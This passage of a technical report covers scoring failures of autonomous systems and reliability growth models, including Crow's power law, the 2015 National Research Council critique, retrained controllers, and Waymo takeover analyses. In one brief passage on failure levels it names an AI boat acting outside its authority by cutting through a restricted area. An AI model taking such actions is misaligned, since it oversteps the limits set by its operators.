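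An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. The driver behind never had to brake, so a simple replay would show that driver running into the slower simulated car. A real driver would probably have braked. The engineers therefore replace the recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions, and check again.

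Across more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, the company counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 that actually happened and 29 that occurred only in simulated replay. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Counting every takeover as an avoided collision would therefore have overstated the number of avoided collisions more than a thousandfold, while counting only actual contacts would have missed over half of the 47.

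These numbers depend on the model of other people's behaviour. Waymo's model produces one response to each situation, but real reaction times vary, and the difference can decide whether two cars touch. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive" and expect that later models may give different results. Replays of a few seconds are also better for identifying collisions than mission failures. They may show that a boat would have hit a buoy, but not whether it would have finished a survey three hours later.

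Newer simulators called world models generate video of what might happen after a different action. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 186 cases built in a conventional simulator, where the researchers could rerun the same scene with a different action and record the true result. The world models received only the footage from before the action changed and often left out events that should still have happened, such as a car emerging from a side street.

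The models' overall scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, where 0 means the event was missing and 1 means it fully matched the true result. Adding evidence from the footage of what actually happened next raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. This check isn't possible in real driving, because nobody can rerun the same moment on a public road.

### How far human scorers agree

Any event that the rules and replays don't settle goes back to people to judge. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, measured how consistent such judgements are. They ran a simple automatic emergency brake on recordings of real traffic and asked three people with backgrounds in automotive engineering to assess 204 occasions when it would have braked. The questions included whether the situation was critical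 and whether the braking was correct.

On the four main questions, all three gave the same answer for 69% to 73% of the events. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. Researchers generally regard 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and anything above 0.80 as strong. A scoring committee might do better, because the three had only an overhead view of the traffic and some of their differences on the five-point scale were just between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

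The trouble is partly that people mean different things by "required" braking. They may mean that the driver would have wanted it, that the situation was dangerous, or that there would otherwise have been a collision. Betschinske and Peters turned the last meaning into an automatic rule. It projects the car forward along its actual path at constant acceleration and counts the braking as required only if the car would have hit the other road user. On average, the three assessors agreed with this rule more than with one another. But in 18 of the cases where the rule predicted a collision and at least one assessor had doubts, a tiny change in acceleration or braking would have prevented the collision.

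Other studies found closer agreement on visible facts than on interpretations. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people rated road scenes. Their Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.927 for whether there was a stop sign but 0.325 for visibility. For *ATBench* (2026), three people labelled 50 unsafe runs by software agents. Their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for the harm done and 67.3% for how the agent had failed.

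Careful definitions can help raters agree even on the causes of failures. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that two raters agreed on the cause of 29 out of 30 errors, which the researchers credit to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour. Scorers of a boat's log would probably agree more often on "passed within 50 metres of another vessel" than on "manoeuvred unsafely". However, the distance rule would miss a fast pass at 60 metres in fog, so the scorers still need a way to flag it.

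### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, which lets scorers classify an event even when no part has broken. Technical component failures include wrong predictions, such as a detector missing a buoy, and slow responses. In an operational loop failure, each output may look reasonable, but the system skips a check, keeps retrying or asks for help too late. For example, a boat might keep trying a blocked channel until its fuel runs low.

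Agentic conduct failures are actions outside the system's authority or safety limits, such as taking a shortcut through a restricted area. Network and governance failures arise from the way several systems, or the people overseeing them, work together. For example, ten boats might pass the same wrong chart correction to one another.

The conduct level is the most useful addition for a scoring committee. A boat that crosses a restricted area may finish its survey early, and a committee that counted only mission failures would record a success. But the levels describe causes, and a serious incident can involve all four, so a committee that recorded one failure at each level would count the same incident four times. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no agreed definition of failure and call for standard categories with severity classes.

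### When a bad decision turns out well

For generative AI, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. Under the same principle, the boat's five harmless wrong decisions would also be failures. The best argument for counting them is that a frozen controller that overlooks one kayak will probably overlook others like it, and the next may be directly ahead. Harmless errors are also more common than collisions, so they provide evidence sooner. Myers and Saigol similarly suggest tracking safety margins where serious outcomes are too rare to measure.

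One argument against counting events that don't stop a mission is that the 75-hour figure excludes them, so counting them would change the requirement without approval. Judging them is also less dependable, because without a reference answer scorers may penalise a decision that was merely unusual. Reviewers can easily be wrong about the reasoning too. Betschinske and Peters warn that people may approve of braking because the scene looked dangerous for another reason, when the braking was really a response to a nonexistent "ghost object". Pan and colleagues themselves caution that a language model's written reasoning may be an after-the-fact account, and many controllers produce no written reasoning at all.

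They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks a sound basis for a decision and hands over to a person. For a survey boat in thick fog, stopping and calling the operator may be the right decision, but it is also a mission failure if the survey remains unfinished.

Separate counts handle both cases better than a single total. The Department of Defense lists incorrect decisions and loss of control, along with major and minor failures, among the things to track over time. For unsupervised use, the boat's scorers would compare the six mission failures with the 75-hour requirement and report the five wrong decisions separately, against their own limit. The stop in fog would count as a mission failure but not as a wrong decision, and the overlooked kayak would go on the repair list even though the boat completed its survey.

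## Tracking reliability growth during development

Each time engineers fix a fault, they change the boat. By the end of a long development test, it may be much more reliable than it was at the start. In that case, the average failure rate over the whole test describes neither the original boat nor the current one. Reliability growth models estimate the system's current reliability from the full test record, including failures of earlier versions that nobody will field.

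### Test, analyse and fix

The usual process is called "test, analyse and fix". *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes technicians running a prototype for several weeks much as a customer would, while a team of design, quality and manufacturing engineers builds improvements into it. Testing then continues on the improved version.

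The Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) uses "repair" more narrowly than usual, to mean replacing a broken part with an identical one, which leaves the failure rate unchanged. Reliability grows only through fixes, which are changes to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating and maintenance procedures that make the failure rarer. For example, replacing a leaking hull seal with another of the same type is a repair, while fitting a better type of seal is a fix.

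Each fix addresses a failure mode, one particular way the system can fail. ReliaWiki's *RGA Overview*, a software vendor's reference page, says that a leaking seal may have several causes, each a separate mode that may need its own fix. Common modes tend to appear first, so early fixes usually bring the largest gains. A fault that stops the boat every 20 hours will probably appear in the first few days, but one that stops it every 2,000 hours has a 78% chance of not appearing in a 500-hour test.

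Engineers can install each fix as soon as it is ready, which raises reliability in many small steps. They can also save the fixes for a break after the test, which produces one large jump in reliability. Most programmes do some of both, because stopping a test to rebuild part of a boat is expensive. The Department of Defense warns that late fixes tend to be less effective, since no test hours remain to discover that one has failed.

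### Duane's plot and Crow's power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane examined failure records from generators, hydromechanical devices and jet engines under development. At each failure he divided the test hours so far by the number of failures so far. He plotted the result against the hours on logarithmic axes, and the points fell close to a straight line. According to NIST's *Duane plots*, engineers in many industries have since seen the same pattern, and the slope nearly always lies between 0.3, for a barely effective programme, and 0.6, for about the best that anyone achieves.

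Suppose a navy tests a new survey boat for 500 hours against the 75-hour requirement, and engineers install fixes as they go. The boat has nine mission failures:

| Failure | Hour t | Hours per failure so far | ln(500/t) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.42 |
| 2 | 18 | 9.0 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 40 | 13.3 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 75 | 18.8 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 120 | 24.0 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 180 | 30.0 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 255 | 36.4 | 0.67 |
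| 8 | 340 | 42.5 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 430 | 47.8 | 0.15 |

The third column holds the values for Duane's plot. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has a slope of about 0.50, well within the usual range.

In 1974 Larry Crow turned Duane's observation into a statistical model. It treats failures as random events whose rate changes over the test, with the expected number by hour t given by

N(t) = λt^β

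Here λ sets the scale and β sets the shape. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If β is below 1, they arrive more and more slowly, which means reliability is growing, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. The slope of Duane's line is 1 − β. (NIST uses the letter β for that slope, so its β is not Crow's.)

For a test that stops at a fixed time T after n failures, the standard estimate is

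β = n / Σ ln(T/t_i)

where t_i is the hour of the i-th failure. Early failures have large logarithms, so a record with most of its failures near the start gives a low β. The last column of the table adds up to 15.83, and β is 9/15.83, or 0.569. With that β, doubling the test time multiplies the expected number of failures by about 1.48 instead of 2.

The failure rate at the end of the test is the slope of N(t) at T, which is λβT^(β−1). Analysts choose λ so that the curve passes through the observed total, making λT^β equal to n. The rate then simplifies to nβ/T, and the current MTBOMF is its inverse:

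MTBOMF = T / (nβ) = 500 / (9 × 0.569) ≈ 98 hours

The plain average is 500/9, or about 56 hours. The boat therefore meets its 75-hour requirement on Crow's figure of 98 hours but falls well short on the plain average. Under the model, the failure rate stays at its last value once engineers stop making changes, so the usual formula for mission success applies. An MTBOMF of 98 hours gives a 78% chance of completing a 24-hour mission, and 56 hours gives 65%.

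The argument for the higher figure is that the plain average counts failures from faults the boat no longer has. If a badly mounted pump caused a failure at hour 6 and engineers have since remounted it, that failure is little evidence of how reliable the boat is now. But Crow's formula uses only the times of the failures, not whether anyone fixed their causes, so it would give the same 98 hours if the failures had become less frequent for some other reason.

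The formula also changes how a programme office can benefit from failure scoring. If the scorers strike out the failure at hour 6, the plain average rises to 62.5 hours, but Crow's estimate falls from 98 to 89 because the boat now appears to have improved less. Late failures affect the estimate far more. One extra failure at hour 490 would lower it to 79 hours, and a second at hour 485 would lower it to 66, below the requirement. So a committee that was strict early in the test and lenient near the end would inflate the estimate even if its total count were about right.

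### Trend and uncertainty

Nine failures could cluster near the start of a test by chance. *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (Lindqvist, 2014) gives two standard tests for this. One, the Laplace test, compares the average failure time with the average expected under a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, each failure would be equally likely to occur at any hour, and the average would be around 250 hours. This boat's average is 163 hours, which suggests reliability growth, though a constant rate would produce an average that low or lower about 3.5% of the time.

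The other test, called the Military Handbook test, doubles the sum of logarithms used to find β. The result is 31.7, compared with an average of 18 for nine failures at a constant rate. A constant rate would produce a value at least that high about 2.4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the failure rate fell, though it doesn't show why. Lindqvist also cautions that both tests can miss a rate that falls and then rises again, as might happen if a late fix introduced a new fault.

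The estimate is imprecise despite the clear trend. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* corrects a small-sample bias by replacing n with n − 1 in the formula for β, which lowers β to 0.505 and raises the estimate from 98 hours to 110. NIST's approximate 80% confidence interval runs from 54 to 201 hours, and its lower end is also the 90% lower confidence bound. Because that bound is below 75 hours, and slightly below the plain average, this test hasn't shown with 90% confidence that the boat meets the 75-hour requirement.

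More failures narrow the confidence interval for the mean time between failures, but slowly. In a worked example from the Department of Defense, two prototypes have 45 failures in 300 hours, and the estimated mean time between failures at the end of the test is 8.1 hours. The 90% interval still runs from 5.7 to 11.9 hours, about a factor of two. A system that fails this often is fairly unreliable, and as it improves, there are fewer failures from which to measure the improvement.

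### Planning the growth

Before testing begins, a programme draws a planning curve showing the reliability it expects to reach after each block of testing. According to the National Academies panel, the test director requires a curve in each programme's test plan but leaves the choice of method open. In a 2011 memorandum, however, the Army told its largest programmes to use a model called PM2, which builds the curve from assumptions about individual failure modes. DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance* also names PM2, along with a planning model based on Crow's work, for hardware and for vehicles that combine hardware with software.

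A programme has to aim for reliability well above its requirement. In the panel's illustration of a PM2 curve, the requirement is 65 hours and the goal at the end of developmental testing is 90. The planners expect to lose 10% when soldiers or sailors take over and conditions become more realistic, which leaves 81 hours. The margin above 65 hours gives the system a reasonable chance of demonstrating the requirement in a test of limited length.

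Two of the inputs largely determine whether the goal is possible. One is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from failure modes the programme intends to fix. This share is never 100%, because some faults lie in a bought-in engine or radio that the navy can't redesign, and others cost too much to remove. The Department of Defense says it typically needs to be at least 90% for newly developed equipment and advises against planning on more than 96%.

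The other input is fix effectiveness, the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of the failure mode it targets. Most fixes don't eliminate the mode entirely. In historical Army figures, the average for a system was 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85, though software fixes may be more effective. A fix of average effectiveness would reduce a seal's leaks from one every 200 hours to about one every 670 hours.

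Together these inputs set a ceiling that engineers call the growth potential. It is the reliability the system would reach if testing exposed every fixable mode and engineers fixed them all:

growth potential = initial MTBOMF / (1 − share fixed × average effectiveness)

Suppose the survey boat starts at 25 hours, the programme fixes modes that account for 95% of the failure rate, and the fixes are 70% effective. The ceiling is then 25/(1 − 0.95 × 0.70), or 74.6 hours, so the boat can't reach 75 hours however long the navy tests it. If the fixes are 80% effective, the ceiling is 104 hours. Engineers often have to estimate fix effectiveness from judgement, and in this example a difference of ten percentage points determines whether the programme is impossible or plausible.

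A start at 25 hours isn't unusually low, either. In the same historical figures, systems started on average at 30% of their eventual goal. The Army's evaluators recommend setting the goal at no more than 80% of the growth potential, because finding the last few rare failure modes takes a huge amount of testing. Under that limit, and with fixes of average effectiveness, even a goal of exactly 75 hours would require the boat to start at about 31 hours.

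During testing, officials need to decide how far a system's reliability can fall below the planned growth curve before it becomes a concern. The Department of Defense describes a method in which analysts simulate thousands of test histories for a system that follows its plan exactly. In one example, the plan reaches 70 hours between failures after 1,875 hours of testing, which implies about 60 at hour 1,000. The analysts set the alarm threshold at that point to about 46 hours, a level that only a fifth of the simulated histories fall below. One in five programmes that are exactly on plan would therefore trigger the alarm, and a programme with an estimated 50 hours between failures, ten short of the plan, could avoid triggering it.

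### Achieved and projected reliability

Tracking estimates the reliability the system has already achieved, using failures that happened while the fixes were in place. The 98 hours for the survey boat is a tracking figure. Projection estimates the reliability the system will achieve once engineers install the fixes they are still holding back, so the estimate depends partly on how effective they expect those fixes to be.

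The Department of Defense works through a projection using simulated data. A system runs for 400 hours with no fixes and has 42 failures, or one every 9.5 hours. Ten of the failures come from modes that the programme will not fix. The other 32 come from 16 modes that engineers plan to fix after the test, and they judge the effectiveness of each fix separately, from 46% to 92%. With a 74% effective fix, a mode that failed four times would be expected to fail about once in the same test. Applying this calculation to all 16 modes reduces their 32 failures to an expected 7.8. Adding the ten failures from the unfixed modes gives 17.8 failures in 400 hours, or one every 22.4 hours.

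That figure is too high because it includes improvement from fixing modes that nobody has found yet. On average, the 32 failures reflect the combined rate of all the fixable modes in the system, including those that did not appear in the test, but the engineers can fix only the 16 modes they have seen. Crow's projection method therefore estimates how fast new modes were still appearing at the end of the test, about one every 31 hours, and removes the improvement assumed for that part of the failure rate. This lowers the projection to 14.8 hours.

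The 22.4 hours is an estimate of the growth potential, which the system would approach only after much more testing. A programme that reported it as the expected result of the next round of fixes would overstate that result by about half. The corrected figure of 14.8 hours also depends on 16 judgements about fixes that nobody has yet tried on the system. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* covers the more common case, in which engineers install some fixes during the test and hold others back, and it keeps the achieved and projected figures separate.

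### What the models assume

The most obvious assumption is that fixes work. Tracking partly tests this, because a failure that wasn't fixed will recur if the test runs long enough. But tracking can't show whether the fix will be included in the boats the navy buys. If the crew stops a leak by taping over a hatch every morning, the failures stop and the estimate rises, but the production boats will leak. The Department of Defense lists temporary fixes like this among the things that inflate the growth rate.

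Projection methods also assume that fixes introduce no new faults. This is often reasonable for a stronger bracket, somewhat less so for rewritten code, and least so for a retrained controller. Another assumption is that failure modes act independently, but moving a pump to stop a vibration may cause a cable to overheat.

Test conditions also have to stay comparable, or reliability can appear to grow when it hasn't. The boat described at the start fails once per 10 hours in a harbour and once per 200 hours in open water. If it spends its first 50 test hours in the harbour and the next 450 at sea, and nobody fixes anything, it might fail at hours 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 250 and 450. Crow's formulas then give a β of 0.45 and a current MTBOMF of about 159 hours. The true figure for that mix of harbour and sea is 69 hours, very close to the plain average of 71.

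Measured reliability can also fall when a system has fewer faults than before. The National Academies panel gives the example of a system that testers run first in the cold and then in the heat. Engineers fix the faults that appear in the cold, yet measured reliability may fall in the second test. Adding new functions partway through development can have the same effect. ReliaWiki describes a less visible source of false growth, which is that operators and maintainers make fewer mistakes as they get used to the equipment. This raises the reliability estimate, but the boat then goes to a crew who have no experience with it.

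Test conditions usually change most at the end of development, when a system moves into operational testing. The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015) reports that reliability is often much higher in developmental tests than in later operational ones, because some failure modes appear more often under realistic use. A smoothly rising growth curve can therefore be accurate for developmental test conditions but overstate reliability in operational use.

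Analysts can check whether the power law fits the failure times. The survey boat's nine failures easily pass the usual test of fit, but with so few failures the test can detect only a gross mismatch. If the fit is poor, CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) advises against using a tracking model to assess the latest version or to extrapolate to a later milestone. The harbour example shows that a good fit isn't enough, since its seven failures also lie fairly close to a power law.

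### The 2015 criticisms and the case for the models

The Pentagon's own test and acquisition offices requested the National Research Council study that became the most prominent critique of these methods. The panel objected more strongly to using growth models for tracking than for planning, and most strongly to using them for forecasting.

The National Academies panel accepted the use of reliability growth models for planning. It reasoned that so little is known about a system before development that no other method is clearly better, provided the planners choose values that similar systems have achieved. It also called the test director's demand for a planning curve "eminently reasonable". For tracking, the panel found the models appropriate if analysts verify the assumptions, but it suspected that many programmes use them simply to fit curves. It doubted that models used this way are clearly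 better than ordinary regression.

Part of the trouble is that the models relate reliability to test hours rather than to fixes. In Crow's model, the survey boat gets slightly more reliable with every hour it runs, but the real boat improves only when someone installs a fix, and then in a step. The Department of Defense handbook, published four years before the panel's report, already addressed this. When engineers install fixes one at a time, the steps are small and a smooth curve is a fair approximation. The handbook recommends tracking reliability within a single block of testing and warns that the model won't fit if a batch of fixes causes a large jump.

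That answer is reasonable, but it depends on noticing the jump. The National Research Council suggests using a model with a separate constant failure rate for each version of the design. Suppose the survey boat's engineers had installed all their fixes at hour 250. The boat had six failures before then and three after, so its estimated MTBOMF would rise from about 42 hours to 83. This model is easier to defend than a smooth curve because it matches what the engineers did. However, the estimate for the current boat rests on only three failures, and people use growth models to avoid relying on such small samples.

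The panel's other general complaint is that a single curve against time leaves out the test conditions. The Department of Defense largely agrees in principle, and calls the need for testing to reflect the operational profile the main limitation of its planning models. The panel argues that programmes apply the models despite this limitation, and that an analyst would learn more by examining the failure modes, test conditions and operators' reports than by looking only at the failure times.

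The greatest disagreement is over forecasting. The panel doesn't support using growth models to predict when a system will reach its requirement, or how reliable it will be at a later date, unless someone first validates them thoroughly. It expects that validation would usually show that the models can't predict beyond the very near future. For example, suppose the navy asks how much testing the survey boat would need to reach 150 hours. Extending Crow's curve with the standard estimate of β gives a total of about 1,350 hours, while NIST's corrected estimate gives about 940. Both totals are based on the same nine failures, and neither allows for changes in the test or the engineering team.

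The Department of Defense makes such forecasts conditional on testing and engineering effort continuing as before, with no large batch of delayed fixes. Few programmes can promise this for another 850 hours. The panel was also wary of using projections as evidence that a programme has met its requirement. If achieved reliability falls well short and only the expected effect of future fixes closes the gap, the panel thought the projection might need support from independent engineering analysis or further testing. The handbook acknowledges that values for the effectiveness of fixes are often subjective.

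The best argument for the models is that a growth curve gives officials a reason to act before the final demonstration test. The Department of Defense reports that programmes relying solely on that test often fail to reach their reliability goals, and by then little money or time is left to change the design. Tracking also uses every failure, so a programme office no longer needs to argue for deleting the ones it has fixed. That removes one opportunity for bias, though projection still requires judgement in choosing the effectiveness values. On a more practical level, NIST says that one or two simple models have worked well across a wide range of industries.

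Despite the criticism, the Pentagon revalidated the handbook in April 2016, the year after the panel reported. A bookseller's catalogue entry, standards.ie's *MIL-HDBK-189 Revision C* (2011), still lists it as current.

The National Research Council and the Department of Defense both think that many programmes rely too much on reliability growth during testing. The Council recounts that an older Pentagon reliability standard drew criticism for assuming that about 30% of a system's reliability would come from its design and 70% from growth during testing. Its panel found that systems too often have more failures in their first developmental test than planners had allowed for in the entire programme. The department also blames low starting reliability for the unacceptably high share of systems that later miss their reliability thresholds in operational testing. Its remedy is to do much more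 reliability work on the design before growth testing starts.

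## Growth curves for controllers that are retrained

Reliability growth models assume that a fix does not affect the rest of the boat, which is reasonable for a new hull seal but not for a retrained controller. Pan and colleagues still propose treating each retraining as a repair, so that reliability engineers can keep using their existing models. This works only to the extent that retraining behaves like an ordinary fix.

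### Retraining compared with an ordinary fix

Suppose the boat has 12 mission failures per 1,000 hours, six of them in encounters with ferries, for an MTBOMF of 83 hours. Engineers retrain the controller and cut the ferry failures by 70%. An ordinary projection assumes the rate of other failures stays at six per 1,000 hours, which gives a total of 7.8 and an MTBOMF of 128 hours. If retraining also makes the other failures 30% more frequent, the actual MTBOMF is 104 hours. If it makes them 70% more frequent, the MTBOMF stays at 83 hours because the additional failures offset the reduction in ferry failures.

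In the extreme case, which engineers call "catastrophic forgetting", new learning replaces nearly everything the network first learned. For controllers that keep learning in use, the Department of Defense considers the problem worse when everyday operations leave out rare but important situations. In its example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may affect how it crosses other brown terrain. Engineers can cause a similar loss by retraining a controller ashore on data with too many ferries and too little of anything else.

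A growth test can easily miss the loss of an ability during retraining. If a boat meets a drifting fishing net about once per 1,000 hours, there is a 61% chance that it will meet none in a 500-hour test. The curve will then look the same whether or not the latest version can still avoid nets.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object more generally that a falling failure rate doesn't mean every update was an improvement. The latest one may have made the system much worse, and the model's estimate will stay high until more failures occur. Even then, the estimate can fall slowly. For the boat with nine failures in 500 hours, the power-law model estimated an MTBOMF of 98 hours. Suppose engineers then install a retrained version that fails every 30 hours. The estimate drops to 87 hours after the first new failure, at hour 530,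 to 78 after the second, and to 72 after the third, at hour 590. The estimate doesn't fall below the 75-hour requirement until the third failure, when it is still more than twice the true figure.

The end of testing creates a similar problem. According to the National Research Council, a growth estimate made after the last test generally leaves out later design improvements. If the improvement is a stronger bracket, leaving it out usually makes the estimate cautious. But if engineers retrain the controller before delivery, the estimate describes the earlier version instead of the one that will be used.

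Growth models also need test conditions to stay comparable, and a new version often comes with a new place to use it. Suppose a navy retrains its boat partly so that it can work more in harbours:

| Version and waters | Hours | Mission failures | Hours per failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, open water | 400 | 2 | 200 |
| Original, harbour | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Original, all waters | 450 | 7 | 64 |
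| Retrained, open water | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Retrained, harbour | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Retrained, all waters | 600 | 11 | 55 |

The retrained version fails half as often in both places, yet its overall reliability figure is worse because it spends a third of its time in harbour instead of a ninth. Analysts who looked only at the totals would conclude that retraining had made the boat less reliable. They would make the opposite mistake if a worse controller were tested in calmer water. The National Research Council thought that analysts could combine contractor and government test data if the environments and scenarios were similar enough, and the same condition should apply to data from successive versions.

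Retraining has one advantage over a mechanical fix. Every boat can receive an identical copy of the new controller, so there is little doubt that production boats will have the change the navy tested. A controller that keeps learning in use doesn't offer this advantage, and the Department of Defense treats test results for such systems as only a snapshot.

### Forecasting Waymo's takeovers

California has published an unusually long record of fleets whose software kept changing. Since 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. Companies must report their takeovers and mileage every year. The cars combine learned components with ordinary software, and companies typically update them during testing.

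In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used a toolset with eight software growth models to analyse 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 takeovers. The models need the distance between consecutive takeovers, but they had only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's takeovers at random within that month's mileage. They repeated this process to check how much the placement affected the results.

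After each takeover, each model forecast how far the cars would drive before the next one. The Goel–Okumoto model gave longer distances than the others, and two models gave shorter ones. Choosing a model by how plausible its assumptions seem has not worked well for ordinary software, so the researchers scored the forecasts against the distances the cars actually drove.

Each forecast is a set of probabilities, such as a 20% chance of a takeover within 2,000 miles and a 50% chance within 6,000. Once the takeover happens, analysts look up the forecast probability of a takeover within the distance actually driven. For a well-calibrated model, a tenth of these values fall below 10%, half fall below 50%, and so on. Too many low values mean that takeovers are happening sooner than forecast, so the model is too optimistic.

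Recalibration uses this record to correct the next forecast. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a takeover within 10,000 miles, but 70% of past takeovers came within the distance to which the model had given a 50% chance. The corrected chance is then 70%. To correct the median distance, analysts find the chance the model had given of a takeover by the distance at which each past one occurred, and take the median of those chances. If that median is 30%, the corrected median distance is the one at which the original model gives a 30% chance, or about 5,100 miles at a constant takeover rate.

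Recalibration greatly reduced most models' bias and brought their forecasts closer together, but it made the Musa–Okumoto model, which had been the best calibrated, slightly too pessimistic. A well-calibrated model can still be vague, so Zhao and colleagues also compared how much probability each model had assigned to the distances that occurred. After the 400th takeover, four recalibrated models that roughly agreed did better than the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto model. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover.

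This is a fairly good result for growth models, but it took hundreds of events, and the survey boat had nine. The scores also cover only forecasts of the next takeover. The researchers recommend the method for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough, because accurate past forecasts give no assurance about a newly installed version.

### Were the cars improving?

From December 2017, companies had to report the date of each takeover. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the next two years of reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox to model individual vehicles. In the model, a car's expected takeovers on a given day equal its mileage multiplied by a rate that all the company's cars share. The paper fits three standard growth curves to this rate, along with a spline, a flexible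 curve that can follow rises and falls the standard curves smooth over.

No single standard curve was best for all four companies. In the best fits, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 takeovers per 1,000 miles to 0.05, Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05, and Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from ten to about 0.1, but the evidence for its high starting rate is weak because all of its takeovers in the first 200 days came from two cars that each drove about ten miles a day.

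Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars had persistently higher takeover rates than others in the same fleet and found almost no sign of it. This is expected of cars running the same software, although Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two takeovers each, which leaves little data for detecting a difference. Overall, the researchers concluded that reliability had improved over the two years.

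In 2026, Pan and colleagues, who include Hong, reanalysed the same 479 takeovers. They used cleaned files from DR-AIR, a public data repository introduced in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). This time they grouped the takeovers by company and month, and assumed that each company's rate changed by a constant percentage every month:

expected takeovers = miles × exp(α + βt)

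Here t is the month, α sets the starting rate, and β is the slope. A negative slope means that takeovers per mile fall over time. Waymo's slope was −0.021 (standard error 0.011), a fall of about 2% a month.

That standard error assumes that monthly takeovers follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If a company expects nine takeovers in a month, it should usually see between six and twelve. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the expected variance, so the researchers multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The slope was then no longer distinguishable from zero.

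The table gives their estimates for all four companies, with the slopes converted to percentages and 95% ranges calculated from the larger standard errors:

| Company | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Monthly change in rate | 95% range | Variance relative to Poisson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,100 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.09 |
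| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.12 |

The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained after the correction. Waymo's was marginal even before it, with a slope slightly less than two standard errors from zero. Waymo's corrected range over two years runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. That includes the halving that Hong and colleagues estimated, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. But the data are also consistent with no improvement, and Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring rather than reporting progress.

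Takeover rates at Waymo and Pony AI probably moved up and down instead of falling smoothly. In the vehicle-level study, the spline fitted much better than the best standard curve for these two companies, but hardly better for Cruise and no better for Zoox. Waymo and Pony AI are also the two companies with excess variance in the other analysis. Waymo averaged about nine takeovers a month, and at that level, twice the Poisson variance implies that the underlying rate varied by roughly a third around its trend. Variation that large makes a 2% monthly improvement hard to detect.

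If individual cars hardly differed, the most likely causes of the extra variation are things the whole fleet shared in a given month, such as a new software version or a different mix of routes. Pan and colleagues suggest route mix, changes in the fleet and clustering of takeovers in particular months, but their correction only allows for the variation and can't explain it. The reports give vehicle numbers, dates, locations, stated causes and mileage, but not the software version, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the takeover rate jumped when engineers installed an update.

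The most recent takeovers in these analyses date from November 2019, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about the cars now on the road.

### Why takeovers per mile are a weak measure

*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the takeover rate as a proxy for reliability and assumes that takeovers follow detected failures in the technology, sensors or communications. Hong and colleagues describe takeovers more broadly, including cases where the driver thinks it is unsafe to continue. Under that description, a company that tells its drivers to step in early will report more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, even if the software is identical.

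Routes also affect how far cars drive between takeovers. Waymo's cars drove about seven times as far per takeover as Zoox's, but Zoox was testing in downtown San Francisco. The data don't include speed, road type or vehicle model, so analysts can't tell how much of the gap is due to the routes.

Comparing a company only with its own past avoids some of these problems, provided its routes and its drivers' habits stay the same. Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that changes in the software will change the drivers' habits. As a car gets better, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention and be slower to recognise danger.

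A growth curve fitted to driver takeovers can show rapid improvement while the test becomes more dangerous. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors per 10,000 miles. Its drivers catch 95% of them and take over unnecessarily five times, so on average they record 14.5 takeovers and miss 0.5 dangerous errors. An update then reduces the dangerous errors to six, but the drivers relax, catch only 85% of them and take over unnecessarily just once. Takeovers fall by 58%, to 6.1, while missed dangerous errors rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

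In this example, the takeover rate correctly indicated that the software had improved, but the car and driver together had got worse. Zhao and colleagues also worry that if regulators or investors judge a company by its takeovers per mile, the company gains by reducing takeovers, whether or not this makes the car safer. They think analysts could make the data more useful by removing unnecessary takeovers and adding dangerous situations that drivers missed, but this would require better monitoring and log analysis.

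### The Pentagon's performance growth curves

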